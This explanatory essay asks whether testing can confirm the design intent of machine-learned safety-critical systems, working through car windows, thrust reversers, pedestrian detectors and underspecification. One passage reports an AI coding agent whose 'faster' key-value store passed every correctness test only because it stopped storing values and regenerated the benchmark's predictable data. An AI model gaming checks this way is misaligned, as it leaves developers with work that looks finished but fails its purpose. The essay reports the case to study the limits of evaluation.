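# Can testing confirm that a machine-learned safety-critical system does what its designers intended?

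## What tests are for in safety engineering

Safety-critical systems, such as aircraft flight controls, car brakes, radiation therapy machines and train signalling, are systems whose failure can hurt people or damage property or the environment. Engineers test them heavily before release. Traditionally, other engineers had written down what each part should do, and testers compared the part with that document. With machine learning, developers now produce some safety-critical functions, such as recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, by fitting a program to a large collection of examples, and nobody writes out the rule that the finished program follows. The question is whether testing can still confirm that such a system does what its designers intended.

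In safety engineering, a system is safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in its setting. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report from the US National Academies, defines risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. The tolerated level varies by setting, so people accept more risk from a military aircraft than from the same aircraft in commercial service. Much of the work is finding hazards, which are conditions of the system that can lead to harm, and making each one rarer or less damaging.

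### One function through the V model

The V model, drawn as the letter V, is the traditional plan for this work. Engineers write increasingly detailed documents down the left arm, from the hazard analysis through the requirements to the design, with the code at the bottom. They then test larger and larger pieces of the product up the right arm, checking each piece against the document at the same height on the left. This is meant to catch mistakes early, when they are easier to fix. The function that reverses a car window when it meets an obstruction is small enough to trace through the whole V.

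The hazard is a closing window with part of a person in its path. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, estimated in the Federal Register (2009) that power windows cause about 6 deaths and 1,955 injuries a year. Most of those killed are young children, strangled or crushed by the glass. Trapped hands and fingers are much more common. NHTSA had already banned switches that a child's knee can press by accident. Automatic reversal also addresses cases where a driver closes the window without noticing someone else's hand.

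A requirement is a written statement of something the system must do or must not do, and here it turns the hazard into a measurement. NHTSA's *Laboratory Test Procedure for FMVSS 118* (2006) sets out the federal rule: a window with automatic reversal must stop and reverse before it touches a test rod, or before it squeezes the rod with a force of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object. This must hold wherever in the opening the tester puts the rod. (The rule binds carmakers who certify the feature. NHTSA proposed in 2009 to make it compulsory on one-touch windows, then withdrew the proposal in a later notice under the heading *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*.)

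*Power Window*, a worked design example from the engineering software company MathWorks, has the same limit of 100 newtons and adds that the window must then drop by about 10 centimetres. The controller detects obstructions through the current in the window's motor. The motor draws about 2 amperes while the window is closing and more than 15 when the window reaches the end of its travel. An obstruction changes the current only slightly, so the controller switches to an emergency operation once the current passes 2.5 amperes. MathWorks' software then generates the code from a model of this design.

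Testing goes back up the other arm:

| Stage | What the testers do | What they test against |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Feed current readings to the detection routine and check that it orders a reversal for each one past 2.5 amperes | The detailed design of the routine |
| Integration test | Join the controller to a motor and window, real or simulated, and measure the force on a trapped object | The design of the whole window system |
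| System test | Hold rods in the window opening of a complete car and measure the squeezing force | The requirements |
| Acceptance | Judge whether the finished window protects the people who will use the car | The hazard analysis |

Each stage can expose mistakes that the one before it cannot. The unit test shows that the routine reacts at 2.5 amperes, but not whether that current corresponds to less than 100 newtons on a trapped arm. The integration test checks this. *Simulink Power Window Controller and Detailed Plant Model*, a MathWorks-style demonstration, does so by running the controller against a detailed electrical and mechanical simulation of the window.

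Traceability is the record that links each requirement to the part of the design that meets it, the code that carries out that part and the test that checks it. An engineer can follow the record in either direction. A requirement with no test is a gap in the test plan, and code that traces to no requirement does something nobody asked for.

The checks fall under two headings, verification and validation, which outsiders often treat as synonyms. Verification is checking that the product meets its written requirements. Validation is checking that the product, and the requirements themselves, serve the intended purpose. The window illustrates the difference. MathWorks asks for a drop of about 10 centimetres. The federal rule allows any of three final positions: as open as when closing began, at least 12.5 centimetres more open than at the moment of reversal, or open enough to pass a rod 20 centimetres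 thick. A window that had closed from fully open to a gap of 5 centimetres, and then dropped by 10, would meet the MathWorks requirement but none of the three federal options. The MathWorks document is a software tutorial and need not follow US law, but a team working from that requirement alone could pass every verification test and still build a window that breaks the federal rule.

Both kinds of check also depend on where and when people will use the product. Bright lamps or sunshine could interfere with windows that detect obstructions by reflected infrared light, so the federal rule requires these windows to work in anything from total darkness to 64,500 lux of incandescent light. For automated vehicles, engineers use the term "operational design domain" for all the places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Safety arguments rely heavily on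 this domain. The National Academies note that the approach works when the product operates in surroundings similar to those its designers considered.

### What a passed test is evidence of

Even for a car window, tests cover very little of what the standard requires. The federal standard applies to rods of any thickness from 4 to 200 millimetres, at any point in the opening. For windows that detect obstructions by contact, NHTSA's contract laboratories use three thicknesses: 5, 100 and 200 millimetres. NHTSA warns manufacturers that a vehicle that passes may still not comply, partly because the standard may allow harsher conditions than the laboratory used. Engineers still trust well-made windows, so their trust must rest on something besides these tests.

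Koopman and Wagner, two specialists in the safety of self-driving vehicles, have given an influential account of what tests are for. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), they argued that deploying a fleet of fully autonomous cars requires verification and validation well beyond road tests. In *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* (2018), they judged that brute-force road testing alone was unlikely to be viable. Koopman explained the reasoning most plainly in the abstract of a 2017 keynote. Dangerous functions have to fail so rarely that a team generally cannot test for long enough to observe the failure rate directly. Standards for safety software therefore concentrate on how engineers develop the product, and testing is used to check how well they followed that process rather than to measure dependability itself.

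When a system test finds a window that squeezes too hard, the team repairs the window. The team also learns that a design review, a unit test and an integration test all missed the fault, so it should check what else they missed. A system test that finds no faults supports the belief that those earlier steps worked. Most of the confidence in the system comes from those steps, and the system test is a spot check on them.

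Safety standards reflect this ordering. They commonly grade functions by a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. In the National Academies' examples, traffic lights might need level 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls level 4. Higher levels require more redundancy and tighter design constraints as well as more rigorous testing. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) makes a similar case for software in general: testing alone is usually not enough to establish a property, so developers should combine it with analysis and with evidence about how they built the software.

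Evidence about process is indirect too. A team can complete every prescribed step and still produce something dangerous, and an auditor who confirms that a review took place learns little about whether the reviewers were paying attention. Testing at least provides direct evidence about the product. The best argument for relying on process is probably the safety record of aviation, where rigorous development is the norm. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person could expect to fly daily for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. No affordable test campaign could have shown in advance that the risk was so low. But pilots, maintenance crews and accident investigators also contributed to that record, so it is better evidence for the whole safety regime than for any one part of it.

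### Three things “testing confirms” can mean

When a developer announces that testing has confirmed a product's safety, the words can carry claims of very different strength.

The most modest claim is that the product met its requirements in every test the testers ran. If they recorded the results honestly, this is true. The claim's value depends on which tests they ran.

A developer may instead mean that the failure rate is below some bound, for example that the window fails to reverse in fewer than one in a million obstructed closings. Tests can provide statistical support for this claim if they resemble real use and there are enough of them. The number of tests needed grows as the bound shrinks, and it soon becomes impractical for the failure rates that safety-critical functions require.

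The most ambitious claim is that the system does what its designers intended in every situation in its operational design domain, including those nobody tested. The standard is what the designers wanted, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of errors but never their absence, and this applies fully here.

For conventional software, engineers can sometimes come close to establishing this last claim by combining tests with other evidence. The window's detection routine compares one number with 2.5. An engineer who reads that comparison knows what the routine will do at every current, tested or not, and a few unit tests confirm that she has read it correctly. Pezze and Young, in their textbook on software testing and analysis, write that each method makes up for weaknesses in the other, and they regret that so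 much of the literature treats the two as separate or even rival choices.

The dispute over machine learning is about whether testing can show that a system will behave as intended in all relevant conditions. Nobody disputes that testers can run a learned system through a thousand scenarios and report the results, or that people can check the statistical claim by calculating from sample sizes and stated assumptions. The problem arises when a developer offers either as proof that the system will behave as intended wherever it is used. James (2026), in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*, reported from an industry conference in June that Koopman saw “a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety” around machines controlled by AI.

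### A function learned from examples

In supervised learning, the kind of machine learning that matters most here, developers start from examples that each come with the right answer, known as the label. For a pedestrian detector an example is a camera image, and its label is “pedestrian” or “no pedestrian”. The program is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Write *f*(*x*; *θ*) for its answer to image *x* when the parameters have the values *θ*. Training is a search for values that make the average penalty over the *n* examples small:

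(1/*n*) × [*L*(*f*(*x*₁; *θ*), *y*₁) + … + *L*(*f*(*x*ₙ; *θ*), *y*ₙ)]

where *y*₁ is the label of the first image, and *L* is a penalty that grows as the answer departs from the label. A computer conducts the search by nudging the parameters again and again in whatever direction lowers the total. The developers choose the examples, the form of the formula and the penalty. They do not choose the rule that comes out.

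A program with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so a low penalty on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples, called the held-out test set, out of training and count the finished program's mistakes on them. If it gets 20 of 1,000 held-out images wrong, its measured error rate is 2 per cent. That is a fair estimate for new images as long as they come from the same sort of source. If the held-out images all show one city in summer, the estimate may not hold for other cities or seasons.

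Such a detector might be used in a car with a forward-facing camera and automatic emergency braking. It examines each image and reports any pedestrian. If the person is in the car's path and too close for the car's current speed, a conventional routine applies the brakes. The detector can miss a pedestrian, who may then be killed, or report one who isn't there, which can make the car brake hard in front of a lorry. Both errors can happen when no part is broken. A separate road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, covers such risks, in which a system works as built but meets a situation beyond its abilities.

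The car's development starts down the V model much as the window's did. Its designers can write a requirement that it brake for any pedestrian in its path, and specify an operational design domain, such as city streets at up to 60 kilometres an hour, by day and night, in rain but not snow. The braking routine gets a detailed design and unit tests. For the detector, though, the next document down would have to define a pedestrian by the brightness and colour of pixels. Nobody knows how to write that definition, which is why the developers turned to machine learning. Koopman and Wagner asked where a learned system's requirements are in the V, and answered that the training data in effect take their place.

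*Testing Software Systems*, a 2022 article on the state of the field, dismisses classic traceability and regression testing (rerunning old tests after a change) as certain to fail for neural networks in autonomous vehicles. That seems too strong. A team can run last year's images through this year's detector and learn something from the comparison, but it can infer less from a pass than it could with conventional code. Koopman observed that engineers usually know what a trained component will do with an input it has already seen, but that they have to try at least some other inputs to find out. A tester who checks the window routine at 2.6 amperes can read the code to be sure about 2.7, but a tester who sees the detector recognise a woman in a red coat has no comparable code to read to determine whether it will recognise a man in a wheelchair.

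## Design intent and where it is recorded when a function is learned

Design intent is what the designers want a system to do and avoid in all the conditions in which people will use it, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The designers of the braking car want it to stop for a man in a wheelchair even if none of their documents mentions wheelchairs. But a test has to compare the car's behaviour with something definite, so how much it can confirm depends on how much of the intent someone has recorded, and where.

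### Desired behaviour, its record and the product

After a workshop sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration in December 2015, aviation specialists from industry and government condensed the aims of existing approval rules into three "Overarching Properties". *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), a NASA memorandum, sets them out. The group assumes that a regulator can confidently approve any product that actually has all three.

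The properties rest on three terms. The *desired behaviour* is the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, including those that come from the safety assessment and from regulations. The *defined intended behaviour* is the record of the desired behaviour. The *implementation* is the hardware or software for which someone seeks approval. A car window could lack any of the properties:

| Property | Statement | How a car window could lack it |
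|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour | The design document asks for a drop of 10 centimetres where the federal rule demands more |
| Correctness | The implementation is correct with respect to the defined intended behaviour, in foreseeable operating conditions | The controller misses an obstruction when the motor is very cold |
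| Innocuity | Parts of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not call for have no unacceptable impact | A leftover factory routine can close the window without checking the motor current |

Correctness is close to verification, and Intent is the half of validation that concerns the requirements themselves. Daw and Holloway explained in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that the group avoided the words "verification" and "validation" because people tend to ignore a definition when they think they already know the term.

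Desired behaviour is narrower than design intent because it covers only what stakeholders express. Applicants for approval may also assume, without justification, that stakeholders know enough to express what they want. This assumption does little harm for a car window, but for a pedestrian detector it leaves out the hard part, which is writing down what counts as a pedestrian.

Whether a product meets a requirement also depends on facts about the world around it. The requirements researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson captured this in a short relation, which Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply to learned systems:

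*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

*D* stands for assumptions about the surroundings, *S* for the specification of what the machine must do, and *R* for the requirement, which is what stakeholders want to be true in the world. The symbol ⊨ means that whenever *D* and *S* hold, *R* holds too. For the braking car, *R* might be that it never hits anyone at a pedestrian crossing. *S* might be that the car recognises every visible pedestrian within a certain distance and brakes, and *D* includes the assumption that people at the crossing are visible to the camera. In thick fog *D* is false, so a car that meets *S* can still hit someone.

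Bennaceur and colleagues argue that with a learned component, *S* is often underspecified and *D* is often implicit. They tested a braking system of this kind in a driving simulator, varying the pedestrian's size and clothing, the direction of crossing and the weather. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with children who looked small in the image, with people crossing from left to right, and with bad weather. For each failure, the engineers could change the system, restate the requirement or tighten the assumptions. The failures in extreme fog showed that nobody had yet decided how much fog the car should be able to handle.

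### When may a thrust reverser open?

Engineers who write every line of code also discover their intent gradually. *The importance of intent*, a 2019 University of York blog post by Rob Ashmore of the British defence laboratory Dstl, gives an example. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing by turning the engine's thrust forwards, and they can be disastrous if they open in flight. The requirement is that they be available only while the aircraft is on the ground. Before engineers can program this, they have to define "on the ground" in terms of signals the aircraft can measure.

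Ashmore's first attempt, rule A, treats the aircraft as on the ground when the weight-on-wheels switches on both main undercarriage struts register weight. But the designers want the requirement to hold even when something is broken, and a damaged switch would keep the reversers locked throughout a landing. Ashmore therefore adds an alternative in rule B, which also treats the aircraft as on the ground when only one switch registers weight, provided its wheel is turning faster than a set speed. The designers also want the requirement to hold in all weather. A crosswind can make an aircraft land banked, with its weight on one strut, and on a wet runway the wheels may slide on the water without turning.

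| Situation | Rule A reports | Rule B reports |
|---|---|---|
| Level landing on a dry runway | Ground | Ground |
| The same, with one switch dead | Air | Ground |
| Banked landing on one strut, dry runway | Air | Ground |
| Banked landing on one strut, wheel sliding on water | Air | Air |
| Just after take-off, one switch stuck on "weight", wheels still spinning | Air | Ground |

The last row goes beyond Ashmore's cases but follows from his rule. The repair for a dead switch makes the reversers available in the air if a switch sticks, which is the hazard the requirement was supposed to prevent.

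The original wording also omits a more basic requirement, that the reversers open on landing. The designers probably thought this was too obvious to write down, but reversers that never open would satisfy the wording, because they are never available in the air. In the banked landing, no switch can settle whether an aircraft with one wheel down should count as "on the ground". A pilot who might still abandon the landing would want the reversers shut.

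Ashmore's list of conditions is open-ended. He recommends thinking about intent because it produces a list of important cases. A team with a learned function can then check how its training data represent each case and how its verification covers it. He admits that this can be difficult, because data from real system failures may be hard to obtain or unethical to collect.

### Where the intent goes when developers supply examples

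With machine learning, developers don't have to try to define "on the ground" or "pedestrian", but they still have to convey what they want. For the pedestrian detector, much of that intent ends up in four decisions.

The developers choose the training examples, and so decide which situations count and how much. If 3 images in 100,000 show someone in a wheelchair, a detector that gets all three wrong adds only 0.003 percentage points to its error rate on the training set. Training will then change the parameters very little to correct those errors. The National Academies committee observes that statistical learning tends to trade worse performance on rare cases for better performance on common ones.

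Annotators then draw a box around each object and assign it a class, usually following a guide. Someone has to decide whether "pedestrian" includes a cyclist pushing a bicycle, a child in a pushchair, a worker halfway out of a manhole or a life-size figure on a poster. These are decisions about when the car should brake, but the person making them may never have seen the hazard analysis.

The loss function, the average penalty that training is meant to reduce, normally counts mistakes of the same size equally. The National Academies committee notes that mistakes in some scenarios do more harm, so error rates there should be much lower, and that developers can weight the penalty to achieve this. If they make a missed pedestrian count *w* times as much as a false alarm, *w* records how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss.

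Finally, the detector produces a score, and the developers choose the threshold above which the car treats the object as a pedestrian. Suppose the scores are well calibrated, so that among images with a score of *p*, a fraction *p* really do contain a pedestrian. If the car ignores such an image, the average cost is *p* × *w*. If it brakes, the average cost is 1 − *p*, because that is how often the stop is needless. Braking is the better choice when *p* × *w* > 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

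*p* > 1 / (1 + *w*)

Designers who consider a miss 99 times as bad as a needless emergency stop should set the threshold at 0.01, and those who consider it 9 times as bad should set it at 0.1. Developers who have already put *w* into the loss function should not apply it again, since training will have raised the scores. In choosing the threshold, designers judge how many people in following cars they will put at risk to protect people on foot, but the finished software may record that judgement only as the number 0.01.

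To find out whether the car is supposed to brake for someone sitting on the kerb, a safety reviewer would have to read the labelling guide, then check the images to see whether the annotators followed it. This is why Koopman and Wagner treated training data as the effective requirements. The National Academies committee likewise says that a learned component has a set of training examples instead of the written functional specification that a traditional component has.

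The committee adds that this kind of specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Even for tiny grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between training examples should get a response between their labels. The committee calls this inherently difficult for some algorithms. It is also not obvious what lies between a photograph of an empty road and one of a child running across it.

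The committee advises writing down how much training data a component needs and along which dimensions the data must vary. Reviewers can at least read and debate such a document. But it describes only the training data, and two detectors trained on data that meet it could still follow different rules.

### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on tests to confirm the intent behind a learned function can be set out like this:

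1. A test confirms intent only if its pass criterion comes from a statement of intent that is independent of the training data.
2. For a learned function, no such statement is complete.
3. A finite set of tests leaves several rules possible, and there is no readable design that excludes the dangerous ones.
4. Use brings untested inputs often enough to matter.

If all four premises are true, a developer cannot infer from passed tests alone that the function will do what its designers intended throughout its operational design domain. Judging premises 3 and 4 requires experiments and data from use, while judging premises 1 and 2 relies more on argument.

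### Does the pass criterion have to be independent?

Conventional testers already accept something like premise 1. If a tester gets the expected answers from the code, she will only find that the code does what it does. In the V model, she gets the expected answers from the design documents instead.

A held-out test set gives weaker protection. Suppose developers label 100,000 street images and set aside 10,000 at random for testing. Their labelling guide tells annotators to mark people who are standing or walking, but omits people who have fallen over because nobody thought of them. The detector learns to ignore people lying in the road. The held-out images were labelled using the same guide, so the test counts this as correct, and the measured error rate could be zero. Random slips by annotators are less of a problem because they tend to appear as errors in the test results, which someone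 may investigate. A mistake in the guide affects both sets in the same way, so comparing the detector's output with the held-out labels will not reveal it.

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) suggests instead that the specification of the test data serve as the requirement, and that developers build the training data to meet it. The people specifying the test data would then have to decide whether it should include people who have fallen over, ideally before anyone collected a training image. The paper acknowledges that developers usually split one collection into training and test data. The National Academies committee wants a separate verification and validation team to set its own data requirements and collect its own data. It also suggests having several teams write requirements independently, and treats good agreement between them as an important sign that the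 requirements are valid. Agreement is weaker evidence if all the teams come from the same company and have read the same accident reports.

Premise 1 is too strict as worded. Annotators know what a pedestrian is without consulting the training set, so their labels on held-out images carry some information about what the designers want. If a detector finds 98 per cent of the labelled pedestrians, the test has confirmed part of the intent, for the kinds of people that the guide covers and the kinds of scenes in the collection. It is hard to deny the weaker premise that a test confirms intent to the extent that its pass criterion is free of the mistakes and omissions in the training data.

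### Can anyone complete the statement of intent?

The most developed recent argument for something like premise 2 is about software written by AI coding agents. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three gaps that can let a program pass its checks and still fail to satisfy the people who wanted it.

- The *requirement gap* lies between what stakeholders want and the requirements that someone has recorded. A car's requirements might omit people lying in the road.
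- The *model gap* lies between the conditions that the developers assumed and those of the real world. ("Model" here means a picture of the environment, not a machine-learning model.) The developers might have assumed a clean camera lens.
- The *evaluation gap* appears when the evaluator, such as a test suite, accepts a program that violates the recorded requirements under the assumed conditions. The requirements might cover pedestrians at night, while the tests include too few night scenes to expose a fault.

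Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a key-value store, a simple database that keeps each value under a name. A developer asked an agent to make one faster, and the agent's version ran about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing the values. The benchmark generated them predictably, so the program could recreate them on demand. Krentsel and colleagues admit they had not thought to state that a store must keep the values its clients supply.

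They think a formal proof can in principle close the evaluation gap once the requirements and the assumed conditions are fixed. They doubt that anyone can certify that the requirement gap is closed in an open and changing world. Some of what people want is tacit, and they can judge a particular case more easily than state the rule behind it. People also change their minds when they see a system at work. For example, a manager may realise that refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid out a four-figure sum. No one can review every situation that might arise. Replacing the stakeholders with a program trained on their past judgements would not help, because it might match every recorded judgement and still disagree with the stakeholders on a new case.

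A pedestrian detector is much like that last program because it learns from annotators' past judgements about images, so the paper's argument about code carries over reasonably well to perception. The evaluation gap is probably harder to close for perception. According to the National Academies committee, formal methods do not scale to large neural networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

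One exception, given by Krentsel and colleagues, is an 8-bit adder that only has to add two numbers from 0 to 255 and return the result modulo 256. It has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and a single formula gives the right answer for each. The requirement and model gaps can both be closed here, but only for the arithmetic. Timing, power use and heat tolerance would each need their own requirements.

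Some learned functions are closer to the adder than to the pedestrian detector. Daw and Holloway's list of case studies includes an airborne collision avoidance system in which a neural network imitates a validated logic table. The table specifies what the network should output and exists independently of it. One could doubt that the table reflects what its designers wanted, but the same doubt applies to conventional software. Another case on the list is a neural network that monitors battery health in an aircraft's power supply. Its assessors could establish Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because they could not show that the data were representative enough.

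Premise 2 is therefore false for learned functions in general. It is plausible for functions, such as pedestrian detection, that developers trained on data *because* nobody could write the rule. Even for these, designers can write down parts of what they want, such as a minimum distance at which the car must react, and test those parts.

### Ordinary requirements are incomplete too

One objection is that the requirement for the thrust reversers was also incomplete, yet aircraft with conventional software fly safely. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argued in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that software engineers routinely deal with weak and wrong specifications, and that machine learning may push them further without creating a fundamentally new problem. Kästner (2025) adds in *Machine Learning in Production* that comprehensive formal specifications are rare in practice.

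Hand-coded and learned functions differ in how fully their written descriptions define a correct output. Kästner's book compares a function that computes tax deductions with one that transcribes speech. The tax function's description refers the programmer to a section of the US tax code, which settles most disputes about the right answer. The transcription function's description gives its purpose, to return the text spoken in an audio file, but leaves open how good a transcript has to be and what to do about mumbling or two people talking at once.

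A failed test also means something different for a learned model. According to *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022), a single input and output that violate the specification count as a bug in traditional software, whereas people expect a learned model to make occasional mistakes. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 test scenes, the testers cannot tell whether it has failed unless someone has specified how many misses are tolerable and of which kinds. For example, a miss at 80 metres on an empty road may be acceptable even if a miss at 10 metres is not.

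The most important difference is how engineers find what they left out. A reviewer who thinks of rain can work out from rule B what will happen on a wet runway. When the function is learned, a reviewer who wonders about people lying in the road can only search the training images for them and run tests.

This reply depends on premise 3, that no readable design excludes the dangerous rules. Incomplete requirements alone do not distinguish learned functions from ordinary ones, so anyone who rejects testing for machine learning on premise 2 alone would have to reject it for aircraft software too.

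### Is a model closer to a requirement than to a program?

A different objection to the complaint about missing specifications is that the model is itself a specification. Kästner titled a 2020 article *Machine learning is requirements engineering*. *SE4AI Requirements and Risks* (El-Soufi and Fleischmann, 2020), a set of student slides that summarises his position, states it as “The AI Model is just a Specification”. On this view, a trained model describes what the system should do, and the developers obtained that description from data instead of from interviews with users. If the car's computer runs the model faithfully and the car still fails to brake, the program is correct and the developers have the wrong model.

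It follows that evaluating a model is validation. *Quality Assurance*, a set of course notes, draws this conclusion because without a specification nobody can establish that a model is correct, only that it fits what its users need. Engineers have always validated requirements without a complete statement to compare them with, by showing people prototypes, running trials and asking whether this is what they wanted. Because no specification exists for a learned function, its testers could use these methods instead of looking for one.

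This is a useful correction for teams that treat a good score on a held-out test set as verification, and it shifts attention from average accuracy to whether the model suits a particular car on particular streets. But it does little to rebut the four premises. A requirement is useful in safety engineering largely because people can read it and object to it. Nobody can read a few million parameters that way, so the people validating the model have to judge it by its outputs on a sample of inputs. Under the Overarching Properties, a model that counted as part of the defined intended behaviour would have to be correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour, and its developers find this difficult to show.

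Verification would only check that the car's computer runs the model as trained. That check is worth doing, but a detector that misses people lying in the road would pass it.

Kästner also argues that engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable components and can treat a learned model as one more of them. The system then has to tolerate some wrong answers from the model. The braking car described so far cannot tolerate a missed pedestrian, because it brakes only for people the detector reports. Its designers would need a radar or another independent safeguard to catch the pedestrians the detector misses, and they would have to show that the safeguard does not fail in the same fog as the detector.

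## Why a model can pass its tests with the wrong rule

Premise 3 is that a learned function could pass a finite set of tests while following any of several rules, and that no readable design excludes the dangerous ones. The part about finite tests is true of all software. Someone could write a car-window routine that reverses at every current above 2.5 amperes except 2.7351, and the unit tests would almost certainly miss the exception. Engineers don't worry about this because they can read the routine, and because no programmer would write it that way by accident. They can't read a learned rule in the same way, so it matters a great deal how often training produces wrong rules that ordinary tests miss.

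### Overfitting and shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures made in the same way. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to go by position.

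A held-out test set exposes overfitting, in which a network learns the peculiarities of individual training examples. The star-and-moon network had instead learned a shortcut, a rule based on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but does not define it. A held-out test set doesn't expose a shortcut if the feature accompanies the right answer there too.

A wrong rule that works on the training data usually works on the test data too, since both sets tend to come from one collection. Suppose a team photographs streets mostly near zebra crossings, so that stripes appear in 99 per cent of the images with a pedestrian and 1 per cent of those without. A detector that only looks for stripes will be right about 99 per cent of the time on both the training images and the held-out test images. If the team collects ten times as many images in the same places, it will measure the detector's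 accuracy there more precisely, but the detector will still miss everyone on a road without crossings. Geirhos and colleagues describe real cases of this kind, such as networks that recognised cows on grass but not on a beach.

A simple inequality shows how little an overall score can reveal. For any two rules *f* and *g* and any test set,

|error rate of *f* − error rate of *g*| ≤ share of test images on which *f* and *g* disagree

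Two rules that disagree only on rare images will get nearly the same score, however much those images matter. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 pedestrian test images show wheelchair users. A detector that misses all ten and finds everyone else scores 99.9 per cent. A detector that finds all ten but misses ten people half hidden behind parked vans gets the same score. Both would meet a requirement to find at least 99.9 per cent of pedestrians, although a car using the first detector would not brake for any of the wheelchair users in the test.

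The team could discover this by scoring wheelchair users separately, but someone would have to think of doing so and label the images that show them. Even a detector that found all ten might miss wheelchair users fairly often once deployed, since ten images are too few to establish a low miss rate.

### Fifty networks with the same score

Underspecification occurs when several learned rules fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that it is a major reason why models perform worse than expected in use. If developers select a model only by its error rate on held-out data, and many possible models have about the same error rate, arbitrary details of training determine which one they get.

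D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

*β* − 1/*D*

where *β* is the rate of transmission and *D* is the average number of days for which someone stays infectious. Early case counts reveal this difference but not *β* and *D* separately. With *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10, the growth rate is 0.2. With *β* = 0.7 and *D* = 2, it is also 0.2. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but if nobody intervenes, the model's equations put about 30 per cent of the population ill at the peak with the first pair and under 5 per cent with the second. No test on more early data could separate them.

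In their image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting values of the parameters. The researchers then tested all 50 networks on ordinary held-out images and on several harder sets.

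| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Severe change of contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Severe motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Severe change of brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in varied settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

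The evidence for underspecification is in the last column. The networks score almost the same on ordinary images, but their scores on pixelated images are more than 20 times as spread out, and a network's score on ordinary images does little to predict its score on pixelated ones. The drop in average accuracy shows only that the other sets are harder.

The effect is weaker for more natural changes. On ObjectNet the spread was only about twice that on comparable ordinary images. Pairs of networks disagreed on 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images, compared with 16 per cent of the ordinary ones, but this is partly because they were usually wrong on ObjectNet and could be wrong in many ways. No one would let a car rely on a detector with 20 per cent accuracy, either. The experiment therefore shows that chance can determine how a network behaves on unfamiliar images, but not how much this matters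 for any particular product.

In a medical example from the same paper that is closer to practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting point. The versions differed more when tested on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. A statistical check suggested that the new camera's smaller set of photographs (287 against 3,712) did not explain the difference. Two versions had similarly calibrated scores on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

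Chance can also determine how heavily a model relies on a shortcut. In another of their experiments, 100 versions of the language model BERT rated how similar two sentences were. All agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But some versions tied occupations to gender much more closely than others. The correlation between a version's associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

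Retraining a carmaker's pedestrian detector on the same images can produce a different rule. The new detector might match the old one's test score and still do worse in fog, so the carmaker can't assume that the old detector's road test results apply to the new one.

### Reading the hospital instead of the lungs

In a case of pure underspecification, the intended rule would score as well as the one training happens to produce. In other cases, the wrong rule scores better than the intended one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information absent from the image, so a network that ignored the marks would have scored worse on the test.

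Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, investigated a similar problem with chest radiographs. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

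The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the two institutions that supplied its training data, Mount Sinai and NIH, and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. It also did worse on each training institution taken alone, with 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. It did better on the mixture because 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent of the NIH images, so recognising the hospital helped greatly in predicting the label. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the radiograph, gave an AUC of 0.861.

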